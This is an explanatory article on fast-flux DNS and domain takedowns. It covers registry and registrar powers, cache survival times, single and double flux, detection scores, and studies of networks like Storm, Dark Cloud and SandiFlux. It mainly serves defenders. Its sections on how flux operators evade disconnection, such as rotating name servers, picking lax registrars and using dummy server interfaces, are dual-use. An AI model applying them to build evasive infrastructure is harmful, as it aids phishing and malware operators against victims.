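# Fast flux, bulletproof registrars and takedowns at the domain-name layer

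## Who can switch off a domain name?

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. People who run phishing sites, spread malware or control networks of infected computers depend on it because a name lets them change servers without losing their visitors. Fast flux, in which the addresses behind a name change every few minutes, has helped them keep their names working. So have "bulletproof" registrars, companies that sell domain names and ignore complaints about them. Police, courts and the companies that run the DNS have responded by acting on the name itself. Several parties can do that, and their powers differ a good deal.

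### From a name to an address

The original design separated names from machines. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Concepts and Facilities*, wanted names that did not have to contain a network address or route. He also expected the database to be so large, and to change so often, that many machines would have to share the work and keep local copies of what they looked up.

A single lookup today runs as follows, in the terms that Hoffman and Fujiwara define in *DNS Terminology* (2024):

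1. A browser on a laptop needs the address of www.example.com. The laptop's own DNS software, the stub resolver, cannot do the whole search, so it sends the question to a recursive resolver. An internet provider, an employer or a public service such as Google Public DNS usually runs this.
2. The recursive resolver checks its cache, the store of answers it has recently received. If the answer is there and still valid, the lookup ends here.
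3. If not, the resolver sends the question to one of the root servers, whose addresses come with its software. The root server returns a referral, which is a list of the name servers for .com.
4. A .com name server returns another referral, to the name servers for example.com.
5. One of those servers is authoritative for the domain: it holds the domain's records and returns the address.
6. The resolver stores a copy and passes the address to the laptop, and the browser connects to that address directly.

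The answers are records. An A record holds an IP address, and an AAAA record holds a longer IPv6 address. An NS record names an authoritative server for a domain. A CNAME record makes one name an alias of another, so the resolver must start again with the second name. The NS records for example.com are stored both in the domain's own zone and in the .com zone, where they produce the referral in step 4. Engineers call the .com entry the delegation. Most takedowns remove or change it, because a resolver with nothing cached cannot find the authoritative server without it.

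Every record also carries a TTL (time to live), the maximum number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it before asking again. Some resolver operators cap long TTLs, and some resolvers, against the standard's advice, ignore very short ones. RSSAC (2015), the committee that advises on the root servers, explained that short TTLs suit data that changes often but produce more queries, while long TTLs keep names working through an outage. Long TTLs also keep a name working through a takedown, as calculated below.

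### Who stands behind a name

The person or organisation that holds a domain is its registrant. Registrants normally buy from a registrar, or from a reseller that sells on a registrar's behalf. The registrar keeps the billing and contact details and sends the registration to the registry, the operator of the top-level domain. The registry then publishes the delegation. The registry for .com is Verisign, an American company.

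The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the root of the domain name system and sits above the registries of generic top-level domains (gTLDs) such as .com. It does not sell domains to the public. Its power comes from its contracts with the registrars it accredits to sell gTLD names and with each gTLD registry. Both sets of contracts contain duties to act on abuse, and both changed on 5 April 2024, according to ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*.

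The operators of country-code domains (ccTLDs) such as .uk or .tk have not signed this contract, so it does not bind them. Many of these domains were already running when ICANN was founded in 1998, and their operators are subject to national law and domestic policies. According to ICANN's *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), a ccTLD may sell names directly or through any registration provider, accredited or not.

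Country-code (ccTLD) and generic (gTLD) registries have much the same technical controls. Nominet, the .uk registry, documents in *Locks* the same "serverHold" status that gTLD registries use to suspend a name. Identity Digital, which operates the Australian registry, ties its status codes to the rules of auDA, the country's domain authority, in *Server Status Codes are Set by Your Domain's Registry*. A ccTLD registry can therefore suspend a name as easily as Verisign can, but its own rules determine whether it must.

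### What each party can do

| Party | What it can do to an abusive service | How far the action reaches | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Delete the content or disconnect the server | One server or account; the name still works and can point elsewhere | The abuser loads a copy onto another host and changes the A record |
| Registrar | Suspend the name (clientHold), lock it, change its name servers, or ask the registry to delete it | The whole domain, for all users, but only names that this registrar manages | The registrar lifts the hold; it can ask for a deleted name back within 30 days |
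| Registry | Suspend the name (serverHold), lock, redirect, transfer or delete it; reserve or create names that nobody has registered | Any name under its top-level domain, whichever registrar sold it | The registry reverses its own action; a registrar cannot override it |
| Court | Order a host, registrar or registry to do any of these things | Companies within its jurisdiction; abroad, only with local help | The court changes or lifts its order |
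| Resolver operator | Withhold or alter the answer to a query | Only people who use that resolver | The operator removes the rule, or the user switches resolver |

The registry ranks above the registrar by protocol as well as by contract. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains that registrars set "client" status codes, registries set "server" codes, and the server codes take precedence. If a negligent registrar leaves a malicious name active, the registry can still switch it off, and the registrar cannot reverse that.

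Registries are nonetheless reluctant to act before the registrar does. ICANN's voluntary *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* recommends that a registry refer most cases to the registrar, which has the contract with the customer, and give it a limited time to investigate. If the registrar refuses or does not reply, the registry may still act. Under the framework, registries should also assess a report within 24 hours of acknowledging it, though they may decide to do nothing. A registry must act, however, if a court in its own jurisdiction orders it to.

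Registries are reluctant to suspend a domain partly because doing so disables all of it, including email. A registry hosts no content, so it cannot remove a page, and the gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group's *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021) points out that it cannot suspend a single subdomain either. Suspension is fine when a criminal registered the name for abuse, but when a criminal has broken into an honest company's website, it harms the company. The registry then does better to work with the registrar, which can help the owner regain control. ICANN's *The Value of Assessing Collateral Damage Before Requesting a Domain Seizure* came after several high-profile seizures had hurt legitimate sites and other investigators.

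Courts are limited by jurisdiction. A registry will often comply with a foreign court order only after a court in its own country adopts it, and formal requests for legal assistance between states are slow, as the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a forum of governments, companies and civil society groups, has noted. A name under another country's ccTLD may therefore stay active even when there is a good case against its owner.

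### Suspension, deletion, seizure and blocking in advance

Suspension, or "hold", removes the delegation from the top-level domain's zone. The registrant keeps the name, but it no longer resolves. The server keeps running, and anyone who knows its IP address can still reach it. Registries prefer suspension because it is effective and easy to reverse if they have made a mistake.

Deletion ends the registration but is usually weaker than suspension. On ICANN's timetable, a deleted name spends 30 days in a redemption period, during which the registrar can restore it. Five days after that period ends, the registry purges the name and anyone can register it again, including the person who abused it. The registries' group calls deletion irreversible, which seems too strong for the first 30 days, but all the guidance recommends suspending the name instead.

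Seizure moves control of the name to somebody else, normally under a court order. ICANN's 2012 guidance, which drew on the American cases against the Rustock, Coreflood and Kelihos botnets, distinguishes three forms:

- "seize and take down", where the name stops resolving and a lock prevents the registrar or registrant from reviving it;
- "seize and post notice", where the name leads to a page announcing the seizure;
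- "seize and operate", where the name leads to a server that the authorities or their partners run, such as a sinkhole, which records the infected machines that try to connect.

A lock freezes a domain's registration details while investigators work, but the name still resolves, so a lock alone does not stop abuse. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *DNS Technical Abuse* (2020) also lists redirection and transfer among the actions that do not stop ongoing abuse. This makes sense for a transfer, because a change of owner need not change where the name points. It is less convincing for a redirect that sends every visitor to a police server.

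A registry can block a name before anyone registers it. It either reserves the name so that nobody can buy it, or registers the name itself and then suspends or redirects it. This is useful only if defenders know which names an abuser will want, as they sometimes do with botnets.

### How long a suspended name survives

The registry can now publish the change quickly. Until 2004, the .com registry updated its name servers about twice a day, and a registrar could wait up to 18 hours for a change to appear. Internet News' *VeriSign Accelerates DNS* (2004) reported a new system that would publish changes in under five minutes. Most of the delay now comes from caches, which the registry cannot clear.

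A resolver that has already fetched the delegation of a .com name may keep it for 48 hours (172,800 seconds). Verisign (2018) gave that figure for delegations in all the top-level domains it ran, and said it was considering lower values for some low-volume ones. The value had long been stable, but it may have changed by 2026.

Take the worst case. A resolver fetches the delegation just before the registry publishes the suspension. For the next 48 hours it can go straight to the domain's own name servers and collect fresh A records. If it collects the last of these just before the delegation expires, that record lives on for its own TTL. The longest survival after the registry acts is then

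publication time + TTL of the delegation + TTL of the A record.

If publishing the change takes five minutes and the A record lasts 300 seconds, a resolver that cached the delegation just before publication can keep finding the name for up to 300 + 172,800 + 300 = 173,400 seconds, or 48 hours and 10 minutes. A resolver whose copy of the delegation is already a day old loses the name in about half that time, and one with no copy can't find it once the change is published. If somebody also shuts down the domain's name servers, only the A records already in caches keep working.

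Fast publication helps new names immediately, but removed names can keep resolving until cached records expire. In 2004 the network engineer Paul Vixie predicted that people would ask for a much shorter TTL to make deletions equally fast, and he hoped ICANN would refuse. A reply to him in the NANOG mailing-list thread *VeriSign's rapid DNS updates in .com/.net* (2004) repeated that VeriSign had no intention of changing its 48-hour TTL, and called the registry's TTL largely irrelevant anyway.

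The reason is that resolvers treat the NS records from the domain's own servers as more trustworthy than the registry's copy, according to an earlier post to NANOG (2004). Once a resolver has received those records, it may keep them for the length of their TTL, which the domain's owner chooses, so a removed name can keep resolving beyond the 48 hours. Researchers call such a name a ghost domain. *Ghost Domain Reloaded* tested a newer variant of the ghost domain attack on 41 public resolver services and found all of them vulnerable. In a wider measurement of 210,000 recursive resolvers, more than a quarter were still affected a month after the name had been revoked and caches had expired. These figures describe a deliberate attack, and an ordinary suspended name should stop resolving much sooner. Resolvers still differ in how they handle delegations, according to *DNS Delegation Revalidation*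 (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. The draft proposes a common procedure that includes protection against ghost domains.

### Botnets and the names they compute

A botnet is a set of compromised machines that one person or group controls, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can use them to send spam, commit bank fraud, spread ransomware or attack other systems.

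Command and control (C2) means the servers and channels through which malware on infected machines reports and receives instructions. If defenders cut the channel, the machines remain infected, but the controller can no longer direct them. A domain name can therefore matter more to a botnet than any one server.

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is code in malware that computes a changing list of domain names where the malware looks for its controller. The controller runs the same code to get the same list and needs to register only one name on it. Defenders who reverse-engineer the malware can also compute the list and block the names in advance.

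Gabriel Andrews, who co-chairs ICANN's law-enforcement working group, described how malware came to use domain generation algorithms (DGAs) at a March 2026 meeting, transcribed in ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026). Early malware carried a fixed IP address, which police learned to seize. Later malware used a domain name, which could point to any address, and police learned to seize those too. Malware then began generating its domain names by algorithm. Conficker, a botnet that appeared in 2008, began with 250 names a day across five top-level domains. A later version produced 50,000 a day across more than 100 top-level domains, or about 1.5 million names a month.

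Blocking on that scale is laborious, and ICANN warned in its 2012 guidance that a single overlooked name can revive a botnet after months of successful containment. A gTLD registry that wants to create the names itself needs a waiver from ICANN, because its contract forbids it to act as its own registrar and requires it to pay a fee per name. Guidance on reserving names conflicts. The registries' group wrote in March 2021 that this needs no specific permission, while the Policy Network had written in November 2020 that ICANN's contracts generally prohibit reserving deleted names, with limited exceptions.

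The controller can't use a computed domain name until a registry publishes it. If a server is seized, he can replace it with one from any of thousands of hosting companies, in any country, and point the old name at it. But each name has only one registry, and if that registry removes the name, no other company can restore it.

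## How does fast flux keep a service reachable?

An abuser who replaces a lost server by hand has to notice the loss, find another machine and change the DNS record, and his site is down in the meantime. Fast flux automates this process. The operator keeps hundreds or even thousands of machines behind one name, publishes a few of their addresses at a time, and swaps those addresses for others every few minutes.

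The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2007) is the standard description of fast flux. The group, security researchers who study attackers by letting them break into decoy computers called honeypots, described two designs, which it named single flux and double flux. TaoSecurity's *Managing and Monetizing Victims* (2007), a blog post from the month the paper came out, put the first detection of fast flux about a year earlier.

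### Single flux

The machines behind the name are mostly home computers that malware has infected. They hold none of the site's content. Each one works as a proxy, which passes traffic between visitors and a hidden back-end server that the Honeynet Project called the mothership. A visit goes like this:

1. A victim clicks a link in a spam message, and his resolver asks the domain's name server for an address.
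2. The name server returns a handful of addresses, often five, with a TTL of a few minutes.
3. The victim's browser connects to one of them, which is somebody's infected home computer.
4. That computer forwards the request to the back-end server, receives the page and passes it back. The victim sees an ordinary website and never learns the back-end server's address.
5. Meanwhile the operator checks which proxies still respond. When the TTL runs out and the resolver asks again, the name server returns a different handful, without the dead ones.

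*Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks*, by Holz, Gorecki and colleagues, gives an example from July 2007. A lookup of thearmynext.info, a domain from a spam email, returned five addresses with a TTL of 600 seconds, all on home internet connections in the United States, Germany and Portugal. A second lookup 600 seconds later returned five new addresses.

Some operators rotated addresses more slowly. In about an hour, the Honeynet Project made three lookups of a site that recruited "money mules", people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. Each answer held five addresses, with a TTL of 30 minutes. The second answer replaced two of the five. The third shared no addresses with the second, but one from the first had returned. The three answers pointed to 11 machines in all. By comparison, the project reported changes as often as every three minutes in other cases.

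If the owner of an infected computer switches it off, a resolver may keep returning its address for up to three minutes when the TTL is 180 seconds, or up to half an hour for the mule site.

Legitimate companies also rotate addresses. A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of websites on servers around the world and sends each visitor to a nearby one. Holz and colleagues found a TTL of only 20 seconds on addresses belonging to Akamai, a large CDN, so a short TTL alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. But a CDN chooses and maintains its servers, while a flux operator relies on whatever machines he can infect, any of which may go offline at any time. To improve the odds that at least one works, he lists five or more addresses, compared with the one to three that legitimate domains commonly return.

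The proxies also save the operator work. In Dark Reading's *Attackers Hide in Fast Flux* (2007), Ralph Logan, then the Honeynet Project's vice president, said that under the older method, when an internet provider shut down a hundred machines, the criminal had to infect a hundred more to serve his content. With proxies in front, one powerful server is enough. The Honeynet Project saw single back-end servers handling thousands of domains, often with the DNS service on the same machine. Investigators who examined a proxy usually found few logs and no illegal content on it. The back-end servers the group monitored hardly changed over long periods, which suggests that the proxies succeeded in hiding them.

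### Storm, Warezov and flux for hire

Dark Reading reported that the groups behind two well-known malware families, Storm and Warezov (also called Stration), had separately moved their infrastructure to fast flux in the months before July 2007. Storm used its infected machines to send spam and relay web traffic. According to CircleID's *Peering into Fast Flux Botnet Activity* (2008), a botnet of this kind advertises only a small fraction of its machines in the DNS at a time, and uses those to lure new victims. The operator therefore has a large reserve of machines, and anyone who looks up the name sees only part of the botnet.

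Until late March 2007, the Honeynet Project could find only two main back-end hosts serving the many thousands of fast-flux domains. It inferred that a small number of groups or individuals had developed the technique.

By the following year there was a market with several layers, according to ICANN SSAC's *SSAC Advisory on Fast Flux Hosting and DNS* (2008), from the committee that advises ICANN on security. Some people wrote malware, others used it to build botnets, and the botnet owners leased dozens to thousands of machines to flux operators, who hosted sites for other criminals. Someone planning a phishing attack could buy the parts separately or pay one flux operator to run everything.

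Bulletproof hosting companies, which ignore abuse complaints about the servers they rent out, still sell fast flux. NSA's *Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory the US agency issued with five partners, describes an advertisement from one such company. The customer adds a "dummy server interface" in the control panel, and visitors' requests pass through it to the real server. Abuse reports and blocklist entries then apply only to the dummy server.

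### Double flux

Single flux leaves the name servers' addresses unchanged. The mule site's two name servers kept the same addresses throughout the hour, and at least one was on a hosting company's network. If the companies connecting those two machines to the internet had disconnected them, no resolver could have fetched a fresh list of proxies, and the rotating pool would have been useless once the cached addresses expired.

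Double flux removes this weakness by rotating the name servers' addresses as well. In the version that ICANN SSAC describes, the customer registers one domain for the scam site and at least one more for its name servers. The flux operator's software then keeps changing the name servers' addresses in the registrar's records, commonly with TTLs of one to three minutes. These addresses also belong to infected computers, which only relay each DNS query to a hidden name server that holds the current list of web proxies. If an internet provider disconnects one of these relays, another takes its place within minutes.

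The advisory adds that the hidden name server replies directly to the resolver instead of through the relay. It still treats the server's address as available only to the relays, without explaining why the reply would not reveal it.

In the Honeynet Project's example, a fake MySpace login page from April 2007, the name servers moved much more slowly than the web proxies. The page had five proxy addresses and five name servers. Four minutes after the first lookup, all five proxy addresses were new and the name servers were unchanged. By the third lookup, nearly two and a half hours after the first, all five name servers had also moved to other home connections.

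The name servers, however, were always called ns1 to ns5 under a single .hk domain, and only their addresses changed. The phishing site's delegation under .com could therefore stay the same. This means that double flux gives defenders a second domain to attack. If the .hk registry had suspended the name servers' domain, the .com site would have failed once caches expired, along with any other site using the same name servers. An operator can reduce this risk by spreading name servers over several domains.

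The NSA and its partners report that double flux now also appears with CNAME records, though they give no example. The operator can presumably keep changing the name the alias points to while the link in the victim's email stays the same, but each of those names is still a domain that somebody can suspend. The older form is also still in use. *The year is 2016, the name is SandiFlux (maybe)* (Godinho, 2025) describes a domain registered in May 2025 for SmokeLoader, a program that installs other malware. Both the site and its name server had several addresses and low TTLs.

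### How many visitors get through?

Suppose that 20% of the proxies are dead at any moment and that each answer lists five. A visit fails only if all five are dead, which happens with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about 1 visitor in 3,125. The same sum gives these failure rates for other cases:

| Share of proxies that are dead | One address tried | Five addresses tried | Ten addresses tried |
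|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3,125 | about 1 in 9.8 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 80% | 4 in 5 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 9 |

RiskAnalytics' *Fast Flux, Double Flux and the Dark Cloud* describes a network that returned ten addresses per query, with TTLs under 150 seconds.

The calculation assumes that proxies fail independently, so that one being dead doesn't change the chance that another is. This is roughly right when the five machines are in different countries and on different networks. It is wrong if one event disables many of them together, for example when a provider disconnects all its infected customers. If such an event has disabled all five machines in just 1% of answers, the failure rate rises about 32-fold, from 0.032% to about 1.03%.

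It also assumes that the visitor's software tries every address on the list. Holz and colleagues note that basic DNS clients use only the first one. Those clients fail 1 time in 5, however many addresses the answer holds. But the operator's checks remove dead machines from the next answer, so the share of dead addresses should be lower on the list than in the whole pool.

Even without those checks, defenders would have to disable about 87% of the proxies to block half the visitors who try five addresses. They had little prospect of disabling that many. In June 2007 the FBI announced that it had identified over a million infected computers in the United States alone. ICANN's SSAC concluded that detecting and dismantling botnets was not an effective way to stop fast flux, because malware such as Storm infected new machines faster than anyone could find and clean the old ones.

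One registry suspension cuts off every visitor once caches expire, however many proxies the operator has. For a .com name with a 180-second TTL, this takes at most about 48 hours and 8 minutes, by the sum in the previous section. Nearly all of that time comes from the cached delegation, so the operator's short TTLs do not give him extra time. If anything, they help defenders, because once the delegation expires from a resolver's cache, the resolver can use the last address it fetched for at most three more minutes.

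Suspending a domain name disables only that name, though. Silicon UK called the domain name the one weak spot of a fast-flux network, but added that the network survives its loss and that other domains may already point to the network. The criminals then have to send out new links, which for phishing means another round of spam. People who have only the old link can no longer reach the site.

### What remains exposed

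| Part of the service | Under single flux | Under double flux | What defenders can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front machines | Easily replaced | Easily replaced | Clean or disconnect them, with little effect on the site |
| Name servers | Exposed, at a few stable addresses | Easily replaced | Disconnect them under single flux; suspend their domain under double flux |
| Back-end server | Hidden, but not replaced by the rotation | Hidden, but not replaced by the rotation | Trace it through a proxy, then seize or disconnect it |
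| Domain name | Exposed | Exposed, with at least one more for the name servers | Suspend or seize it |
| Registrar account | Exposed | Exposed, and in frequent use | Freeze it and record who tries to use it |
| Traffic between layers | Visible to anyone who controls a proxy | Visible to anyone who controls a proxy or a DNS relay | Capture it and follow it to the back end |

The Honeynet Project deliberately let a flux network infect one of its honeypots, and showed that the traffic between layers is a weakness. Logan said the honeypot could capture what passed between the proxy and the mothership. A proxy has to know where to send its traffic, so an investigator who controls one can find the next machine in the chain, which may be the back-end server or another relay.

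A back-end server can be hard to shut down even after it is found. The Honeynet Project warned that this can take much longer when the server is with a bulletproof host in a country with lax laws. If police do seize it, the operator can suffer badly, since one server may serve thousands of domains. But an operator who has kept a copy of the content can load it onto another server and redirect the proxies there, and the domain names in emails already sent to victims will still work.

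The registrar account is most exposed under double flux, because the operator must keep using it to change the name servers' addresses. ICANN SSAC passed on a suggestion that registrars freeze a suspect domain's name-server settings and log every attempt to change them, which would give investigators time to trace the updates. But the account may not be the operator's own. In *Initial Report on Fast Flux Hosting*, written for an ICANN working group, Konings (2009) says that attackers also look for existing domains with a good reputation, because investigators are more suspicious of new ones. If the attacker has broken into an honest owner's account, a suspension hurts that owner too.

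### Why a slow registrar was valuable

A slow registrar does little to protect a site on an ordinary server, because the hosting company can disconnect the server without touching the domain name. Fast flux makes disconnecting servers nearly useless, and while the back-end server stays hidden, how long the site stays up depends largely on how quickly somebody suspends the domain. If one registrar suspends a name six hours after the first report and another takes ten days, the same network gets 40 times as long to operate at the second, not counting any extra time from DNS caching.

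In 2008, ICANN had no policy on how registries or registrars should respond to a complaint about fast flux, so each set its own procedure. People who responded to phishing wanted sites down within hours, but when a company refused to cooperate, they had to go to the police or a court, which often took days or weeks. At the time, phishing sites stayed online for an average of 3.3 to 4.5 days, according to monthly figures that ICANN SSAC took from an industry group. The committee believed that many fast-flux sites lasted much longer. This would not have shown in the average, which also included ordinary phishing sites and was lowered by the rapid changes of address.

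Double flux made the choice of registrar matter even more, because it works only if the registrar lets a customer change name-server information frequently, which the Honeynet Project noted is unusual in normal domain management. Some registrars already prevented this by checking who was requesting a change before accepting it, blocking changes made by scripts, or setting a minimum TTL, for which the committee gave 30 minutes as an example. With a minimum of 30 minutes instead of three, a resolver could hold a dead relay's address ten times as long. The committee found that these measures appeared effective but were not applied uniformly, so an operator could choose a registrar that did not use them.

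The expired IETF draft *Double Flux Defense in the DNS Protocol* proposed bypassing registrars by having DNS software discard name-server records with TTLs under 24 hours. That rule looks too broad, since some legitimate services also use short TTLs on these records. ICANN SSAC wanted any limit on changes to accommodate such services.

Losing a domain cost the operator little. Phishers paid registration fees with stolen credit cards. The Honeynet Project found that .info and .hk were among the most heavily used endings, and these were often among the cheapest. The group thought lax resellers might also explain their popularity. An operator could therefore accept losing every name eventually, as long as each lasted long enough to pay for the next round of spam.

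Konings reports that the vast majority of registrars criminals used to register fast-flux domains were unwitting. Some registrars, and more often their resellers, appeared to be helping. Nobody had prosecuted a registrar for this by January 2009, although reports had linked one ICANN-accredited company to a large number of fraudulent domains. The working group discussed working with certified investigators to suspend domains faster, but when it published, it had not agreed on any next step or even on a definition of fast flux.

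## How is fast flux detected, and how common is it now?

ICANN's working group could not agree on a definition of fast flux, but Holz and colleagues at the University of Mannheim and a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin had already reduced it to a formula. They looked for a trait that operators can't easily hide. Fast-flux operators rely on infected home computers, so their addresses belong to many different internet providers, while a lookup of a site on a CDN usually returns addresses from just one network.

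### The Mannheim flux score

The researchers look up a name, wait for its TTL to expire, and look it up again. They count the distinct IP addresses in the two answers, and the distinct autonomous systems to which those addresses belong. An autonomous system is a network, or group of networks, under one operator, such as AT&T or Deutsche Telekom. The flux score is

1.32 × number of addresses + 18.54 × number of autonomous systems,

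and a domain counts as fast flux if it scores above 142.38. To set these values, the team took 128 fast-flux domains that it had checked by hand and 5,803 legitimate ones, and calculated the weights and threshold that best separated the two groups.

One extra network adds as much to the score as 14 extra addresses:

| Addresses | Autonomous systems | Score | Fast flux? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 13.20 + 148.32 = 161.52 | Yes |
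| 10 | 6 | 13.20 + 111.24 = 124.44 | No |
| 20 | 1 | 26.40 + 18.54 = 44.94 | No |
| 94 | 1 | 124.08 + 18.54 = 142.62 | Yes, barely |
| 2 | 2 | 2.64 + 37.08 = 39.72 | No |

Two lookups of a typical flux domain might return ten addresses in eight networks, with each answer listing the addresses of five home computers. Twenty addresses in one network look more like a large company's servers. An operator who publishes only one address at a time can't score above 39.72 on two lookups, however many machines he controls.

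In tests by Holz and colleagues, the score classified 99.98% of domains correctly. They expected operators to start imitating CDNs and recommended adjusting the weights from time to time.

### Telling a botnet from a content delivery network

A large CDN can have more addresses than a botnet. *Fast Flux Service Network Detection via Data Mining on Passive DNS Traffic* (Lombardo, Saeli and colleagues, 2018) reports 2,852 addresses for the file-transfer service WeTransfer, compared with 1,831 for the SandiFlux botnet. Putting all the WeTransfer addresses into the Mannheim formula would give a score of about 3,783, more than 26 times the threshold. The formula is meant for two lookups and is unreliable when applied to weeks of observations.

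WeTransfer's addresses were all in one autonomous system, while SandiFlux's were in 354. Lombardo and colleagues therefore measure how spread out the addresses are for their number:

(autonomous systems − 1) ÷ addresses.

This gives 0 for WeTransfer, 0.19 for SandiFlux and 0.7 for ten addresses in eight networks. The method then raises the figure if the number of networks is typical of a botnet, which brings SandiFlux to the maximum of 1. It also stores 30 days of history and checks whether new networks keep appearing, since a CDN draws on a fairly stable set. When the spread is low, it multiplies the indicators instead of averaging them, so one low value pulls the whole result down.

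The team tested this on a month of traffic from a company with 391 machines, after adding 47 recordings of malware that used fast flux. The method found all 47 and raised four false alarms. The machines had looked up about 1.3 million different names, so an error rate of 0.02%, the Mannheim figure, would have meant about 260 errors. The comparison slightly favors the newer method because it first discards known CDNs, the 10,000 most popular websites and any name with a TTL above 30 minutes. The team works for aizoOn, which sells the product. The team had also added the fast-flux traffic itself, so a company with no infections could have received four alarms that month, all false.

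Another test compares the location of a domain's IP addresses with that of the resolver looking them up. Hu, Knysz and Shin, in *Measurement and Analysis of Global IP-Usage Patterns of Fast-Flux Botnets*, looked up the same domains from 240 computers on four continents for three and a half months in early 2009. CDNs usually direct users to nearby servers, so only 23% of the addresses for their example CDN were on a different continent from the resolver, compared with 68% for a double-flux domain. The figure for an ordinary website with a few fixed servers was 54%, so the test is good at recognising CDNs but can't identify a botnet by itself. It also requires observers around the world, which few companies have.

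Hu and colleagues found flux that the Mannheim score would probably miss. The Mannheim formula gives name servers a weight of zero, but about 30% of their fast-flux domains rotated only the addresses of their name servers. One had 370 name-server addresses and 16 for the website. Four other domains published a single address with a TTL of no more than a minute, but replaced it only about once a day. The researchers thought the owners were trying to move before anyone blocked them.

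Defenders also have to choose between making their own lookups and watching those that users make. According to *PASSVM* (2020), which describes a later detector, repeated lookups take a long time, and an operator who controls the name servers can notice them and send false answers. Watching existing traffic avoids both problems, but can produce false alarms when a legitimate company uses low-end hardware. In 2025 the NSA and its partners said that quickly separating malicious from legitimate activity was an ongoing challenge. They advised defenders to keep a list of the CDNs they expect to see and exempt those from blocking.

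### The first counts, 2007 to 2009

Holz and colleagues applied their score to 7,389 domains from spam emails that arrived in August 2007. It flagged 2,197 of them (29.7%). Many shared a registered name and differed only in their prefix, so the team counted only 563 separate registrations. The team also looked up 33 fast-flux domains every five minutes for seven weeks and saw 18,214 addresses in 818 autonomous systems.

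About 4.4% of lookups for these sites failed, compared with 0.01% for popular legitimate sites, mainly because the name servers were unavailable. That is far above the 0.03% failure rate calculated earlier for a visitor with five proxies to try, so the name servers were probably less reliable than the rotating set of proxies.

In *Fast Flux Service Networks*, Konte, Feamster and Jung started from 115,000 spam emails and found 384 "fluxing" domains in 21 scam campaigns. They monitored the domains between 14 January and 9 February 2008 and used a loose definition, counting any domain whose DNS records changed at least once. Three campaigns, one selling medicines and two selling replica watches, each used more than 1,000 web addresses. The other 18 used 15 or fewer each but accounted for 186 of the 384 domains, so nearly half the domains were probably not fast flux as the Honeynet Project had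 described it.

The medicine campaign used all but 73 of the 9,521 web addresses in the study, so the watch sellers must have relied almost entirely on the same machines. This fits the findings of a study by Jose Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks and Thorsten Holz, which Nazario described in CircleID. In six months of data on nearly 1,000 domains, they found only a handful of distinct botnets using fast flux, with a few thousand computers involved at any one time. Nazario called fast flux a smaller problem than widely assumed, although the crimes brought in significant money. The count covers only machines that appeared in DNS answers, and the researchers estimated that they could see about 1% of the Storm botnet.

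The two studies differ on how soon criminals used a new domain. Nazario and Holz found that most domains sat idle for more than 30 days before use, and hoped that registrars could disable them in that time. Konte and colleagues reported that over 40% of their domains were new in January 2008 and were used immediately, but also that they had collected the domains from spam received between October and December 2007. Unless somebody re-registered the names, one of those dates must be wrong, so Nazario and Holz's finding seems more reliable.

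Many of the domains lasted a long time. When Konte and colleagues checked in May 2008, 271 of the 384 were still active. Three Chinese registrars managed 257 of those, and two of the three registrars had ICANN accreditation.

Hu and colleagues covered a wider range of abuse in 2009, taking most of their 5,169 domains from lists of phishing and malware sites and from spam. Only 179, or 3.5%, used fast flux, which suggests that most online criminals managed without it. Another 4,694 were suspicious but used far fewer addresses, typically adding one or two every few days. The Mannheim team had looked only at spam and had counted every prefix separately, so the difference between its 30% and this 3.5% isn't evidence that fast flux had declined.

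### Dark Cloud and SandiFlux

One fast-flux service, now known as Dark Cloud, may have lasted for more than a decade. The security company RiskAnalytics noticed it in July 2014, when it had hundreds of addresses. Its operators sold it as bulletproof hosting, and some domains stayed on it for years.

By early 2018, Lombardo and colleagues could see two fast flux networks, Dark Cloud and SandiFlux, that shared no IP addresses. Dark Cloud's machines were mainly in Ukraine and Russia, and its customers included shops selling stolen card data. Most of SandiFlux's machines were in Romania and Bulgaria, and it served GandCrab ransomware. From 26 March, all the domains appeared to use SandiFlux.

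The same study shows that address counts can mislead. Its 55 domains returned 10,747 addresses, but 7,640 were fictitious and had to be decoded into real ones by malware called Nymaim. The other 3,100 or so probably belonged to infected machines. Akamai had earlier analysed a fast-flux botnet with more than 14,000 addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Investigation reveals large botnet hiding behind Fast Flux technique*. Lombardo and colleagues link the fictitious addresses to a network that Akamai described in 2017, so Akamai's total may include some too.

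The most detailed recent study is Godinho's *On the Move*, from Bitsight, a company that sells data on security risks. Godinho followed one double-flux network through 2024 and found 193 domains, 42 of them for name servers, and 2,960 IP addresses in 73 countries, with the most addresses (831) in Mexico. Bitsight could match about two-thirds of the addresses to an organisation, and 94% of those belonged to telecommunications companies, which suggests home internet connections. The machines all presented the same security certificate, which earlier research had linked to a malware sample from 2017. Based on that certificate and several of the domains, Godinho linked the service to Dark Cloud and SandiFlux with high confidence.

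The number of infected machines could be well below 2,960, since home connections often change address. The network could also be larger than it looked, because Godinho found customers by following the addresses and name servers they shared, and would miss any customer with a separate pool. According to the NSA and its partners, one bulletproof host advertises separate pools.

Godinho could tell what 87 domains were used for. Of these, 44 were for command-and-control servers, 27 delivered malware and 16 were websites, including a phishing site and forums for stolen credentials. The pharmacies and watch shops of 2008 do not appear among them, but the studies are hard to compare because Konte and colleagues started from spam, while Bitsight discovered the network through SmokeLoader malware.

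### Fast flux for sale

Bulletproof hosts have advertised fast flux since at least February 2008. In 2024 Godinho found four such services that were easy to reach, and others that dealt only through private messages and charged $200 to $700 a month. He also counted nearly 1,200 posts about fast flux on criminal forums between 2007 and 2024, three-quarters of them from 2021 onwards. The increase may reflect growing demand for fast flux or just more activity on the forums.

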